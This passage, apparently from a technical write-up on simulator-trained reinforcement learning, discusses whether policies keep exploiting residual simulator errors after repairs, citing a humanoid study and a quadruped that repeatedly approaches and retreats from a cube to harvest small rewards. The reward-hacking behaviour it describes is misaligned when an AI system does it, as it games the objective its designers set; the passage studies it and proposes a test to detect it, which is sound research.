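### Whether exploitation comes back

A repaired simulator is still imperfect, so in theory it will usually still rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order. The remaining errors matter in practice if policies learn to exploit them during training. In the humanoid study, the new data per round grew from about 0.2 hours in the first round to one hour in the fifth, and was still about 0.4 hours in the seventh. The need for so many rounds suggests that new policies kept exploiting faults after earlier corrections, but Amigo and colleagues do not report which exploits appeared in each round.

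A policy trained with PPO in the same simulator lifted the real box only once in ten attempts. It may have exploited simulator errors that the policies trained with the paper's own method had not, or it may have learned badly. In a separate task, where a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, PPO learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting small rewards. Better predictions of how the cube moves would not stop this, because the fault is in the reward.

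MBPO's hopper is the most encouraging case, since its simulated and real returns stayed close with constant retraining and short rollouts. A web simulator's developer could train a fresh policy after each repair, preferably with more than one learning method, and measure its success rate in both the simulator and a real copy of the site. If the gap between the two rates closes for the old policy but reopens for each new one, the repairs are only shifting exploitation to other simulator errors.
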